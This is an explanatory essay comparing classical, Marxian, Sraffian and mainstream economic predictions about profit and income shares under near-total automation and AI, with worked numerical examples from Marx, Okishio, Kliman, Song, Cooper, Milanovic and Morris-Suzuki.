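# Classical, Marxian and mainstream predictions for income and power under near-total automation

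## What do surplus, value and profit mean in these theories?

Near-total automation means that machines, including AI systems, do almost all productive work while some people still work for pay. Economists disagree about who would receive the income of such an economy, and their answers about full automation seem opposed. In Karl Marx's theory, profit comes from the unpaid part of human labor, so profit would seem to disappear if machines ran the whole economy by themselves. In the growth models that most economists use today, full automation could give the owners of capital nearly all income.

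This conflict is partly real and partly a matter of vocabulary. Marx traced profit to hours of human work, while modern growth economists measure capital's income in goods. An economy without workers could have many goods left over at the end of the year but no hours of work to generate profit in Marx's sense.

### The four schools

The classical economists, of whom William Petty, Adam Smith and David Ricardo are the best known, wrote between the late seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. Kurz (2006) describes their analysis as centred on the annual social surplus. They first treated this surplus as the income of the propertied classes, paid as rent or profit, and some of them then asked how workers might share in it.

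Marx (1818–1883) adopted much of this framework and rebuilt it around labor time, and Marxian economists still use his categories. Sraffians follow the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works and in 1960 restated classical theory in terms of physical quantities of goods, without needing labor time to measure value. They are still called neo-Ricardians, a name Marxist critics gave them.

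Mainstream economists, also known as neoclassical or marginalist, explain wages and the return on capital by the same rule, that each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Classical theory treats wages and profit asymmetrically. According to *Neo-Ricardian economics* (2008) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, it takes the methods of production and the wage as given, and profit is whatever remains.

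### Physical surplus

In classical theory, the physical surplus is the output left over after replacing everything used up in production, including the workers' food. For example, a farmer who grows only corn starts the year with 100 units, sows 80 and pays the other 20 as wages, which the workers eat. The harvest is 130 units. Setting aside 100 units to do the same again next year leaves a surplus of 30, which is a 30% rate of profit on the 100 units advanced. The surplus and the advance are both amounts of corn, so calculating the rate of profit requires neither prices nor hours of work.

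Ricardo reasoned much like this in an 1815 essay, on the reading set out in Roncaglia's *The Rediscovery of Ricardo*. *The more, the merrier* (Di Bucchianico and Le Donne, 2025) collects plainer examples from his contemporaries. Robert Torrens imagined a farmer who spends 100 quarters of corn (an old measure of volume) and harvests 150, for a profit of 50%. In 1825 John Ramsay McCulloch, a follower of Ricardo, supposed that 700 quarters spent on wages and 300 on seed and other costs returned 1,200, for a profit of 20%. McCulloch also denied that profit arises in trade. He argued that a boot-maker who spends 40 shillings making boots and sells them for 50 takes nothing from the customer, since the customer makes the same sort of gain in another line of work. Both gains come from producing more than production consumes.

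Historians still argue over how far Ricardo held this view, and Samuel Hollander has long rejected that reading of him. McCulloch moved toward reasoning from prices in later editions of his book. The arithmetic matters more here than who held the view, and it is the same whether the 20 units of corn feed workers or fuel machines.

### Labor value and surplus value

Marx asked how much human labor the same harvest contains. The labor value of a good is the total labor time needed, directly and indirectly, to produce it under normal conditions and with average skill. In *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, the opening section of *Capital*, he gives the example of the power loom in England, which halved the labor normally required to weave a length of cloth. Hand weavers still took as long as before, but an hour of their work now produced only half as much value.

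Some of the labor in a product is past labor, spent on the materials and tools. The rest is living labor, the work people do in the current period. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives the example of 20 pounds of yarn containing 60 hours of labor. Of those hours, 48 went into the cotton and the worn-out part of the spindle, and the spinner added 12.

The same split applies to the corn farm. Suppose its workers put in 100 hours of living labor. Of the 130 units harvested, 80 replace the seed, leaving a net 50 units, so each unit has a labor value of 2 hours. The harvest is worth 260 hours, 160 carried over from the seed and 100 added by the workers. Their wage of 20 units is worth 40 hours. The other 60 hours are surplus value, the value workers create beyond the value of their wages. On this farm, the surplus value of 60 hours is the labor value of the physical surplus of 30 units.

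Marx's names for the two parts of capital follow from this. Spending on machines and materials is constant capital, written *c*, because its value passes into the product without growing. In Marx's example, a machine that is worth £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days adds £1 of value to each day's product, and it can never add more value than it loses. Spending on wages is variable capital, *v*, because the workers it hires produce more value than they cost. In his standard illustration, a capitalist spends £410 on means of production and £90 on wages and produces goods worth £590. Of this, £410 is value transferred from the means of production, and the remaining £180 is new value, half of it wages and half surplus value, *s*.

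Measured against wages, that gain is 90/90, or 100%. Marx called this the rate of surplus value and treated it as the degree of exploitation. Measured against all the capital, the gain is 90/500, or 18%, which is the rate of profit, *s/(c+v)*. *Capital Vol. III Part I* explains that capitalists watch the rate of profit because they advance the whole sum and want a return on all of it.

Surplus value covers more than business profit. Marx reworked an 1815 estimate for an acre of wheat, putting wages at £3 10s. and surplus value at £3 11s. The farmer kept only £1 2s. of that surplus as profit and interest. The landlord took £1 8s. in rent, and the remaining £1 1s. went to tithes, rates and taxes.

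### Wealth and value

Marx agreed that machines help produce things, a point often raised as an objection to him. By wealth he meant useful goods, and he thought that people, nature and machines all contribute to making them. When a draft program for the German workers' party called labor the source of all wealth, Marx replied in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that nature is "just as much the source of use values". Air and virgin soil are useful but have no value in his sense, because no one worked to make them.

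Marx's claim about machines concerns only value. Machinery, he wrote, "creates no new value, but yields up its own value to the product". Beyond its wear and running costs, a machine works free of charge, as wind and water do. If a new machine lets the same workers make twice as much cloth, society has twice the cloth, but each yard contains less labor than before. *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy*, a blog essay by heteconomist, extends the point to robots that learn. They could become steadily smarter and produce more and more goods without adding any new value.

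Pointing at a productive robot therefore does not refute Marx. A critic has to show that value in this sense does not govern profit.

### Prices of production

A farm with one crop needs no prices, but in an economy with many goods, owners compare returns across industries and move their money toward the better ones, which tends to even out the returns. Prices of production are the prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit.

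This gave Marx a problem, since industries differ in their organic composition of capital, the ratio *c/v*. An industry that spends 80 on machines and materials for every 20 on wages has a ratio of 4. If only wages generate surplus value, industries with few workers should be the least profitable, and they are not. In *Capital Vol. III Part II* Marx takes five industries, each with a capital of 100. The one that relies most on labor spends 40 on wages and produces 40 of surplus value. The most mechanized spends 5 and produces 5. Surplus value totals 110, an average of 22 each. In the simple case where each industry uses up all its capital within the year, every industry sells its output for 122 and earns 22%. The most labor-heavy industry therefore earns 18 less than the surplus value its workers created, and the most mechanized earns 17 more. Total prices still equal total values, at 610.

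Sraffians reach prices of production without labor values. The New Palgrave entry has an example with three industries making tools, raw materials and food, where food stands for the workers' subsistence:

| Industry | Tools used | Raw materials used | Food used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | 15 | 20 | 17 tools |
| Raw materials | 5 | 7 | 4 | 28 raw materials |
| Food | 10 | 6 | 11 | 35 food |

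In an economy that uses up exactly what it makes, only one set of relative prices lets each industry buy back its inputs. For example, a tool might have to exchange for 3 units of raw material or 2 units of food. If every industry then gets 30% more output from the same inputs, the same relative prices still work, and each industry earns a 30% profit on its inputs. When the surplus is a different percentage for each good, the rate of profit and the prices have to be solved for together. Sraffians object that Marx calculated the rate of profit first, from labor values, and then used it to calculate prices, which does not work in general.

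### Production functions and shares of income

Mainstream economists start from a production function, a formula for the most output that given amounts of inputs can yield. With capital *K* and labor *L*, a common form for output *Y* is *Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ, a number below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. If each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, the formula also determines the labor share, which is the part of income paid for work, and the capital share, which is the rest.

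With one unit each of capital and labor, income splits evenly between them. If capital then rises to 100 units while labor stays at one, and ρ = ½, output rises about thirtyfold and the labor share falls to 9%. If ρ = −1 instead, output almost doubles and the labor share rises to 99%. In the first case the inputs are gross substitutes, meaning that accumulating one raises its share of income. In the second they are gross complements, and accumulating one lowers its share. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 for gross substitutes and below 1 for gross complements. When it equals 1, accumulating capital doesn't change the shares.

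The claim that the owners of capital would take nearly all income thus depends on machines and people being gross substitutes. It is also a claim about shares of income rather than levels of pay. In the first case the labor share falls to 9%, yet total pay rises to five and a half times its old level, because 9% of the much larger output is more than half of the old output.

Mainstream economists often use the word profit only for what a firm earns above the normal return on its capital. Under perfect competition, this profit is zero. What Marx and the classical economists called profit is closer to what mainstream economists call capital income.

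### Near-total and full automation

Full automation is the limiting case in which no human labor enters production anywhere. It differs from near-total automation in more than degree, because several arguments hold in one case and fail in the other. The corn farm illustrates the difference. Suppose that machines replace the workers and burn as much corn for fuel as the workers used to eat, and ignore the cost of building the machines. The farm still uses up 100 units and harvests 130.

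| Human work per harvest | Labor value of a unit of corn | Physical surplus | Surplus value | Rate of profit in value terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2 hours | 30 units | 60 hours | 30% |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes | 30 units | 59.6 minutes | 30% |
| None | 0 | 30 units | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |

With a single hour of work left, the worker earns back the wage in about 24 seconds and spends the rest of the hour producing surplus value. The organic composition has risen from 4 to 499, but the rate of profit has not changed. Without that last hour, surplus value and the labor value of the seed and fuel fall to zero, so the formula for the rate of profit becomes zero divided by zero. The barn looks the same in all three years, but Marxians and Sraffians disagree about whether its owner still makes a profit in the third.

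The rate of profit holds steady in the table only because surplus value per hour of paid labor grows a hundredfold. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx expected the rate of profit to fall as machines replaced workers, well before they had replaced all of them.

Mainstream models also have a discontinuity at full automation. If labor and machines are gross complements, labor's share of income can rise toward 100% as machines multiply, provided that production still needs some human work. If production no longer needs any, labor's share falls to zero, however high it was just before.

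The word "anywhere" makes the definition of full automation strict. A factory without workers does not meet it if other people in the economy have jobs. In such an economy, even a wholly automated industry can draw profit through prices of production, as Marx's most mechanized industry did in part. As heteconomist points out, people in a purely mechanized economy would presumably still do some things for themselves and each other, but no one would hire them to do so in order to sell the product.

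## Why did Marx expect profit to fall as machines replace workers?

The corn farm kept its 30% rate of profit down to the last hour of paid work, but Marx expected the rate to fall in real economies. He argued that owners can make up for lost workers for a while by getting more unpaid labor out of those who remain, but only up to a limit, while the value of machines and materials grows faster than the wage bill.

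### Why owners replace workers

In Marx's theory, an owner buys a machine to cut costs, and a machine that saves labor does not always do that. The Marx scholar Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, takes from the first volume of *Capital* the rule that an owner will buy a machine only if the value it passes on to each product is less than the wages it saves on that product.

When Friedrich Engels edited *Capital Vol. III Part III* after Marx's death, he worked up an example of this rule from Marx's notes. An article contains 17½ shillings of materials, ½ shilling of wear on machinery, 2 shillings of wages and 2 shillings of surplus value, for a total value of 22 shillings. A new machine halves the labor and triples the wear. The article now contains only 21 shillings of value, so society can make it with less work. But the owner's costs are 20 shillings either way, so the owner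 keeps the old machine.

When a machine cuts costs, the first owner to install it can sell at close to the old price and keep the difference. Competitors have to follow or lose money, and the price drops until the advantage disappears. By then the whole industry employs fewer workers for each pound of capital. Marx concluded that the rate of profit falls as a result, perhaps first in that industry and then across the economy, and that this fall is "wholly independent of the will of the capitalist".

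### The falling rate of profit

In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx uses a basic example of 100 workers who earn £100 and create £200 of new value, leaving £100 of surplus value. If their employer uses £50 of machines and materials, the rate of profit is 100/150, or 66⅔%. If the same workers use £400 of machines and materials, surplus value is still £100, but the rate of profit is only 100/500, or 20%. Marx thought industry develops in this direction, with each worker handling more and more equipment and raw material.

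The rate of profit can fall while total profit grows. In another of Marx's examples, the workforce grows from two million to three million while constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million. Surplus value grows from 2 million to 3 million, but the rate of profit drops from 33⅓% to 16⅔%. Marx thought this was normal because he expected total employment to keep growing. If machines reduced the total number of workers, he wrote, it "would cause a revolution", since most people would no longer have a place in production.

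The rate of profit mattered to Marx because he saw it as the reason owners invest. As it falls, small owners turn to speculation and fraud to earn more than the average, and crises follow. A crisis leaves factories idle and destroys much of the value of existing capital. Surviving owners can then buy equipment cheaply and hire at lower wages, so the rate of profit recovers and the cycle starts again.

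### The upper bound

Higher productivity also raises the rate of surplus value, because workers need less time to produce the goods they live on. Marx argued that this gain is limited. Suppose 24 workers each do 2 hours of unpaid labor a day, or 48 hours in total. If two workers on a 12-hour day replace them, they can do at most 24 unpaid hours, even if they "could live on air" and needed no wages.

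Marx had worked through a milder case in the first volume of *Capital*. An employer with 100 workers who each do 3 unpaid hours a day gets the same 300 unpaid hours from 50 workers who each do 6. Halving the workforce again would require 12 unpaid hours from each of 25 workers, and halving it once more would require each remaining worker to work all 24 hours of the day unpaid.

Let *L* be the year's living labor in hours, *v* the part that covers wages, and *c* constant capital. The rest of the living labor is surplus value, so the rate of profit is (*L* − *v*)/(*c* + *v*). This is highest when wages are zero, and then it equals *L*/*c*. The rate of profit therefore cannot exceed living labor divided by constant capital, however hard owners drive their workers.

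For Marx's 100 workers, *L* is worth £200. The last row of the table continues his series.

| Machines and materials | Rate of profit when half the labor is unpaid | Upper bound (all labor unpaid) |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 66⅔% | 400% |
| £100 | 50% | 200% |
| £200 | 33⅓% | 100% |
| £400 | 20% | 50% |
| £4,000 | 2.4% | 5% |

With £400 of constant capital, owners could never get back to a profit rate of 66⅔%, because the rate would be only 50% even if workers earned nothing. This part of Marx's argument is sound, but it remains an open question whether the value of machines and materials keeps growing relative to living labor.

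### The Fragment on Machines

Marx had made a bolder argument in 1857–58, in notebooks first published around 1940 as the *Grundrisse*. In a passage now called the "Fragment on Machines", he describes something close to near-total automation. The worker "steps to the side of the production process" to watch over it, and output depends far more on science and technology than on hours of work. Marx concludes that labor time must then cease to be the measure of wealth, and that "production based on exchange value breaks down".

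Marx does not mean that machines become the source of profit. In the same notebook he rejects the Earl of Lauderdale's view that capital creates value separately from labor, citing the pamphlet *Labour Defended*. According to the pamphlet, a road-builder may share in road users' profits, but the road itself cannot. Marx expected workers to eventually take control of their own surplus labor, after which people would measure wealth by their free time.

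Heinrich thinks this argument fails and that Marx later abandoned it. The rule for adopting machines limits how far owners will mechanize. Value includes the past labor in machines, so labor time still measures value when work moves from the spinner to the machine-builder. Even if value became hard to measure, it isn't clear why capitalism would collapse. Heinrich points out that Marx was writing during the crisis of 1857 and expected it to bring revolution, but the crisis soon passed and left capitalism stronger. In *Capital*, Marx explains the "contradiction" much more simply. Owners care about the surplus value in a product rather than its total value, and the same methods that make goods cheaper also increase the surplus value.

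The point about past labor holds only while people still build the machines. If machines build other machines, the human labor in them dwindles too. So Heinrich's objection shows that heavy mechanization need not end production for exchange, but it doesn't establish what happens at full automation.

### From a falling rate to an absolute limit

Later Marxists argued from the falling rate of profit that capitalism must break down. Henryk Grossman, a Polish economist working in Frankfurt, gave the best-known version in *The Law of Accumulation and Breakdown of the Capitalist System* (1929). He took a numerical model that the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer had built to show that capitalism could keep expanding, and ran it for many more years than Bauer had.

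The model starts with constant capital of 200,000, wages of 100,000 and surplus value of 100,000. Constant capital grows by 10% a year and wages by 5%, while surplus value always equals wages. The rate of profit falls from 33⅓% at the start to about 9% by year 35. By then, surplus value of roughly 525,000 no longer covers the 537,000 that owners need to keep expanding at these rates, even if they consume nothing.

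The breakdown in this model follows from the assumption that the value of constant capital must grow by 10% every year. Owners who expanded more slowly would not run out of surplus value. A loss of workers does not cause the breakdown, since the wage bill is more than five times as large at the end as at the start.

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel linked the breakdown directly to automation. His *Late Capitalism*, from the early 1970s, calls automation the "absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production" (quoted in Morris-Suzuki, *Robots and Capitalism*), because removing living labor shrinks the total mass of surplus value. This goes beyond Marx's claim about the rate, since the mass can fall only if hours of work fall faster than the unpaid share of each hour rises. Mandel held that partly automated industries still produce surplus value, while fully automated ones produce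 hardly any.

Mandel's later essay *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour* (1985) concluded that full automation is impossible under capitalism because it would abolish profit, money and the market. He expected a long depression instead, with partial automation, mass unemployment and pressure on wages. But even if full automation would end profit, it doesn't follow that it is impossible. In Marx's account, each owner adopts machines because doing so is individually profitable, whatever it does to profits overall. No single owner would therefore have a reason to stop, even though owners as a group would have reason to regret the result.

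Some more recent writers think capitalism has already reached its limit. The German theorist Robert Kurz (not the Kurz who wrote about the classical economists) set out to derive an absolute limit to capital in *The Crisis of Exchange Value* (1986). According to Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, Kurz eventually believed that global capitalism had passed the point where the accumulation of surplus value begins to collapse.

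### Song's model of AGI adoption

A recent model makes these assumptions explicit. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, studies the spread of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over almost any kind of work. Like Marx, Song assumes that only living labor creates new value. The economy has *L* units of work to do, and AGI does a share *α* of them. Workers do the rest for a wage *w* and produce *e* units of surplus value for every unit of wages. Total surplus value is then

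*s* = *e* · *w* · (1 − *α*) · *L*

Owners also have old constant capital, *c*₀, and pay a cost *m* for each unit of work they hand over to AGI. The rate of profit is

*r* = *e* · *w* · (1 − *α*) · *L* / [*c*₀ + *m* · *α* · *L* + *w* · (1 − *α*) · *L*]

As *α* approaches 1, the top of this fraction goes to zero because no one is working. The bottom goes to *c*₀ + *m* · *L*, which Song assumes is positive, so the rate of profit goes to zero. For a given level of AGI capability, every increase in *α* lowers the rate, even when AGI is cheaper than labor.

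Song then adds time to the model. AGI becomes more capable and cheaper, and owners adopt it much faster once it costs less than a worker, much as in Marx's rule for machines. New kinds of work also appear, so the total amount of human work shrinks only if adoption outpaces them. These are the results of a run with made-up numbers, where *c*₀ is 40 and *e* is 1.2:

| Time | Share of work done by AGI | Living labor | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
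|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 120 | 85.7% |
| 26.2 | 0.15% | 129.7 | 155.7 | 91.5% |
| 35.4 | 64.7% | 50.3 | 60.3 | 43.6% |
| 39.7 | 87.8% | 18.1 | 21.7 | 25.5% |
| 49.0 | 99.0% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6% |
| 59.0 | 99.94% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.3% |

The rate of profit rises at first because new work appears before owners adopt much AGI, then collapses. It would collapse even if Song did not keep the rate of surplus value constant, because by the last row the remaining workers create only 0.24 units of new value. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit could not exceed 0.6%.

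The cause is *c*₀, the old capital of 40. By the end, AGI costs almost nothing and wages are tiny, so *c*₀ makes up over 99% of the capital advanced. Song's zero limit is mathematically valid, but it depends on some constant capital keeping its value, measured in human labor, while human labor disappears.

### The cheapening of machines

Marx himself gave a reason to doubt that constant capital would keep its value. In the chapter on counteracting influences in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, he asks why the rate of profit had not fallen faster, given the enormous investment of the previous thirty years. He lists six forces that slow the fall:

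- Owners lengthen the working day or make people work harder.
- They push wages below the normal cost of keeping a worker.
- Rising productivity makes machines and materials cheaper.
- Unemployed workers provide cheap labor for new trades that use few machines, such as luxury goods.
- Foreign trade makes food and materials cheaper, and investment in less developed countries earns higher profits.
- Shareholders in railways and similar companies accept modest dividends, which keeps these machine-heavy firms out of the general rate of profit.

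Most of these forces weaken as automation advances. Longer hours and lower wages can't lift the rate of profit above the upper bound, and no labor-intensive trades or less mechanized countries remain once machines do the work everywhere. But the cheapening of machines grows stronger, because automated factories also make the machines.

A one-good economy shows how much this matters. Suppose that growing a unit of corn uses up *a* units of corn and *l* hours of living labor. The labor value of a unit of corn, *λ*, includes both, so *λ* = *aλ* + *l*, and therefore *λ* = *l*/(1 − *a*). The corn used up is the constant capital, and it contains *aλ* hours of labor. The ratio of living labor to constant capital is therefore *l*/(*aλ*) = (1 − *a*)/*a*.

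Hours of work cancel out of the upper bound on the rate of profit. If machines replace 99% of the workers without using more corn, each unit of corn, including the corn used as an input, contains 99% less labor, so the bound doesn't change. The bound falls when growing corn uses more corn. On the corn farm it fell from 62.5% to 30.3% as work shrank from 100 hours to one, because the machines burned corn for fuel, but it could not fall below 30%. With many goods the algebra is longer, but the bound still depends on the quantities of goods that production uses up, not on hours of work.

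This changes the outcome in Song's model. If the labor needed to replace the old equipment shrinks in step with the labor still in use, *c*₀ falls from 40 to about 0.04. With the rest of the model unchanged, the rate of profit dips to about 41% in the middle of the transition and returns to 85.5% by the end.

Marx thought that cheaper machines would slow the fall in the rate of profit without stopping it. In his example, a factory spinner works up vastly more cotton than someone at a spinning wheel, but the value of that cotton has risen by much less. He allowed exceptions, such as a rise in productivity that cheapens every part of capital equally. He also wrote that the rate could even rise if surplus value grew while machines became much cheaper. Engels wrote the next sentence in the published text, insisting that in reality the rate falls in the long run.

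### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a theorem that goes against Marx's account of competition. If owners adopt a new technique only when it lowers their costs at current prices, and real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit will be higher than before once the technique has spread and prices have adjusted. The theorem applies to industries whose products go directly or indirectly into the goods that workers buy.

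The corn economy gives a simple example, with a real wage of 0.3 corn per unit of labor:

| Per unit of corn | Technique 1 | Technique 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn used up | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Labor | 1 | 0.3 |
| Wages, in corn | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Total cost, in corn | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 35.1% |
| Organic composition (*c/v*) | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Rate of surplus value | 67% | 289% |
| Upper bound, (1 − *a*)/*a* | 100% | 53.8% |

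Switching to technique 2 is the kind of change Marx had in mind. It uses more corn and much less labor, and it raises the organic composition more than fourfold. Owners switch because it lowers their cost from 0.8 to 0.74. After everyone has switched, the upper bound on the rate of profit has nearly halved, as Marx would expect, but the rate itself has risen toward that bound, to 35.1%.

Repeating the process doesn't lower the profit rate either. At a cost of 0.74, no owner would adopt a third technique that used 0.74 corn or more, even if it needed no labor, because it would save nothing. Any technique they adopt must use less corn, which keeps the upper bound on the profit rate above 35.1%. A technique that used 0.7 corn and almost no labor would give a profit rate of nearly 43%. The bound reaches zero only if *a* reaches 1, when the harvest only replaces the corn used to grow it, and owners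 would never choose such a method at this wage.

The theorem's weak point is its fixed wage. If the wage rose from 0.3 to 0.5 corn per unit of labor with technique 2, the rate of profit would return to 25%. If workers instead kept their 60% share of net output, it would fall to 16.3%. Some Marxists defend the falling rate of profit by assuming that wages keep up with productivity. This defense requires workers to keep their bargaining power while machines replace them, which is hard to reconcile with Marx's own view that unemployment holds wages down.

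### Kliman's reply

The American economist Andrew Kliman rejects the method of Okishio's theorem and defends the temporal single-system interpretation of Marx. "Temporal" means that the price of seed corn when the farmer buys it can differ from the price of corn at harvest. "Single-system" means that values and prices depend on each other instead of forming two separate sets of accounts. Kliman argues that the theorem holds only if inputs and outputs have the same price, and that it compares two settled states, one before and one after a single innovation. Marx was describing continual innovation, with prices falling all the time.

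The corn example shows the difference this makes. With technique 1, a unit of corn contains 2 hours of labor. In the first year of technique 2, farmers buy seed and pay wages when a unit of corn is still worth 2 hours. They advance 0.74 units of corn, or 1.48 hours, for each unit they harvest. That unit contains the 1.3 hours in the seed plus 0.3 hours of new work, or 1.6 hours. The profit is 0.12 hours, a rate of 8.1%, down from 25% before the change. Yet the farmers end the year with 35.1% more corn than they advanced.

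If no further innovation comes along, the rate of profit in hours is 13.2% in the second year and 18.1% in the third, and it gradually approaches the 35.1% rate in corn. If innovation continues, the gap between the two rates may never close. For example, if new methods cut the labor in a unit of corn by 26% every year while farmers still harvest 35.1% more corn than they advance, the rate of profit in hours is zero every year.

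Kliman's reply therefore weakens one use of Okishio's theorem, which proves that the rate of profit rises when inputs and outputs are valued at the same prices. The proof does not cover a rate based on what owners originally paid for their inputs, and that rate can fall. The Marxist economist David Laibman objected that a 1996 example of Kliman's produced a permanent fall only because its machines lasted forever. If old machines wear out or owners scrap them, he argued, the two rates should converge. In a later version he conceded that the rate based on original cost could stay permanently below Okishio's.

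This way of counting also suggests a reason to keep *c*₀ fixed, as Song does. Equipment counted at its original cost can keep a large value after human labor has almost disappeared. But that value lasts only until the owners have written the equipment off, and its replacements would contain hardly any labor.

The physical rate matters more for who receives the goods, because a farmer with 35.1% more corn can eat it, sell it or plant it. The rate based on original cost matters most to people in debt. If money prices fall as fast as the labor in each good, a farmer who borrowed at 10% to buy seed loses money in the first year of technique 2, despite the larger harvest. If money prices stay level, the same farmer records a profit of 35.1%.

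## Can automated industries earn profits while people still work elsewhere?

In Marx's theory, a factory without workers produces no surplus value, but prices of production give its owner a share of the surplus value created where people still work. How long this can last depends on how much paid work remains and how much the machines are worth.

### A robot sector and a mixed sector

Peter Cooper, who writes the blog heteconomist, worked through an example economy in which one sector runs on robots alone and the other uses both machines and workers. In a year, the robot sector uses up $100 of robots and materials. The mixed sector uses up $20 of machines and materials and pays $40 in wages, and its workers produce $40 of surplus value.

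| Sector | *c* | *v* | *s* | Value of output | Price of output | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $125 | $25 | 25% |
| Mixed | $20 | $40 | $40 | $100 | $75 | $15 | 25% |
| Total | $120 | $40 | $40 | $200 | $200 | $40 | 25% |

Suppose both sectors sold their output at its value of $100. Robot owners would make no profit, while owners in the mixed sector would make $40 on an outlay of $60, or 67%. Some robot owners would therefore move into the mixed sector's business. Robot-made goods would become scarcer and more expensive, and the mixed sector's goods would become cheaper, until both kinds of owner earned 25%. The table ignores the change in each sector's size. At those prices, the mixed sector's owners keep only $15 of the $40 that their workers produced, and the robot owners get the other $25. This transfer happens through prices,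 because customers pay $25 more than the value of the robot-made goods and $25 less than the value of the rest.

Cooper adds that the equal rate of profit keeps automation attractive, because an owner who replaces workers with machines produces less surplus value but does not lose profit.

The robot owners' profit still has to come out of what the mixed sector produces. This is what happens if the mixed sector shrinks while the robot sector stays the same:

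| Size of the mixed sector | Surplus value | Capital advanced in both sectors | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $40 | $160 | 25% |
| Half | $20 | $130 | 15.4% |
| A tenth | $4 | $106 | 3.8% |
| None | $0 | $100 | 0% |

Exploiting workers harder would do little to keep the rate of profit up. With the workforce at a tenth of its original size, the rate could not exceed 7.8%, even if the remaining people worked for nothing.

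As in Song's model, the fall in the rate of profit depends on the robots keeping their value while human work disappears. Cooper values them at the price their owners paid, following the same temporal reading of Marx as Kliman. But if whatever halves the work in the mixed sector also halves the labor needed to build robots, the robot sector uses up only $50 of constant capital, and the rate of profit stays at 25%.

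### Services that only people can provide

The economist Branko Milanovic (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Marx's theory seems to imply that AI will drive profits toward zero, but most people expect it to raise them. Milanovic thinks both could be right, depending on what happens in the rest of the economy.

Milanovic expects automation to increase demand for work that people do better than machines, or that customers prefer people to do, such as nursing, coaching, tending bar, top-level cooking and sport. These jobs need little equipment, so they would generate a lot of surplus value relative to the capital invested in them. Competition would then shift much of that surplus to the AI sector, in proportion to its enormous capital. AI profits could therefore be high, but only if demand for human-made services also rises. He argues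 that the rate of profit would fall to zero if AI took over the whole economy. He thinks mainstream economics leads to the same result, because nobody would have wages to spend.

In Cooper's example, the mixed sector, where people still work, has to grow as fast as the robot sector to keep the rate of profit from falling. If the robot sector doubles to $200 and the mixed sector stays the same, the rate drops from 25% to 15.4%. If the mixed sector also doubles, the rate stays at 25%, and if it triples, the rate rises to 31.6%. Milanovic's condition is therefore hard to meet while AI capital is growing quickly, but less so if chips and data centers get cheaper.

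The new services would also have to be run for profit. Marx held that work produces surplus value only when an employer hires people in order to make a profit. Nurses in a public hospital and self-employed coaches do useful work, but they produce no surplus value for AI companies to share. People often do several of the jobs Milanovic lists for public employers or for themselves, so an economy could have many human services and still provide little support for AI profits.

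A reader who commented on the essay doubted that demand for human work would last. The reader argued that people prefer human work today because they grew up when nearly everything was human-made, and that someone who has read and listened to AI-generated work since the age of five may never notice a gap in quality. But Milanovic doubts that people would admire an AI-generated ice-skater as much as a human one, however beautiful the skating. Audiences may well care who is skating even when they don't care who wrote an advertisement. Nobody has yet observed a generation that grew up with AI, so the size of the human sector in thirty years is a guess.

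### The perpetual innovation economy

The historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki looked for the remaining surplus value inside the automated industries. In 1984 she agreed with Mandel that automating all work, including services, was incompatible with capitalism, but she thought highly automated manufacturing could survive in a capitalist economy for a long time.

Her argument starts from a factory robot that learns its job when a spray painter guides its arm through the motions. The robot can then repeat them endlessly. Software has separated the painter's skill from the painter, so the company can own, copy and sell that skill.

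People still have to write and improve the software, and their employers gain surplus value from that work. But software never wears out, so the labor in it is spread over more and more products. A program that takes 10,000 hours to write adds 10 hours of labor to each product if it is used to make 1,000 of them, but only 36 seconds if it is used to make a million. Unless the company keeps a monopoly over the technique, which patents and copyright help protect, competition pushes the price down toward the value of this small amount of labor and the profit disappears. To keep earning profits without a monopoly, the company has to keep paying people to develop new software and products. Morris-Suzuki called an economy that runs this way a perpetual innovation economy.

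Her evidence came from Japan, where the number of robots rose from about 3,000 in 1978 to more than 19,000 in 1982. The profit rate of Japanese companies stayed between 5% and 6%, when it should have fallen if automation were already squeezing out surplus value. From the mid-1970s to 1982, total employment grew by about 8% and manufacturing employment by 3%. Employment also shifted toward technical and professional workers, whose number grew by 29.4% between 1975 and 1982, compared with 4.3% for production workers. Among machinery makers, only the planning, research and development departments added staff between 1977 and 1980.

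These figures fit Morris-Suzuki's account, but they are a weak test of it. She conceded that Japan's automation might be too recent or too limited to affect profits noticeably. Its 19,000 robots were few compared with a workforce of tens of millions. Technical jobs have also multiplied in countries with fewer robots, and a profit rate measured in money is little evidence of where the profit came from.

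Mandel had anticipated the idea that surplus value could move into research, but he argued that capitalists could never turn all workers into scientists, because factories depend on a hierarchy between those who plan and those who carry out orders. Morris-Suzuki answered that companies would not need to, because they could divide research and programming into routine tasks, as factories had done with manual work. She described architects who could only rearrange building parts from a computer's fixed menu, and a Japanese government guide that urged companies to make scientists file their results on standard forms. She foresaw a few well-paid researchers above a large number of insecure, poorly paid data workers.

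This arrangement only postpones Mandel's limit, because companies also have a reason to automate innovation. The AI company Anthropic warned investors in early November 2026 that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In another amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. If AI does most of the inventing, then on Morris-Suzuki's account the last large source of surplus value in automated industry disappears. She concluded that no value could be created and no exchange could occur in a society where preprogrammed machines made everything, but the Sraffian economist Ian Steedman soon disputed this.

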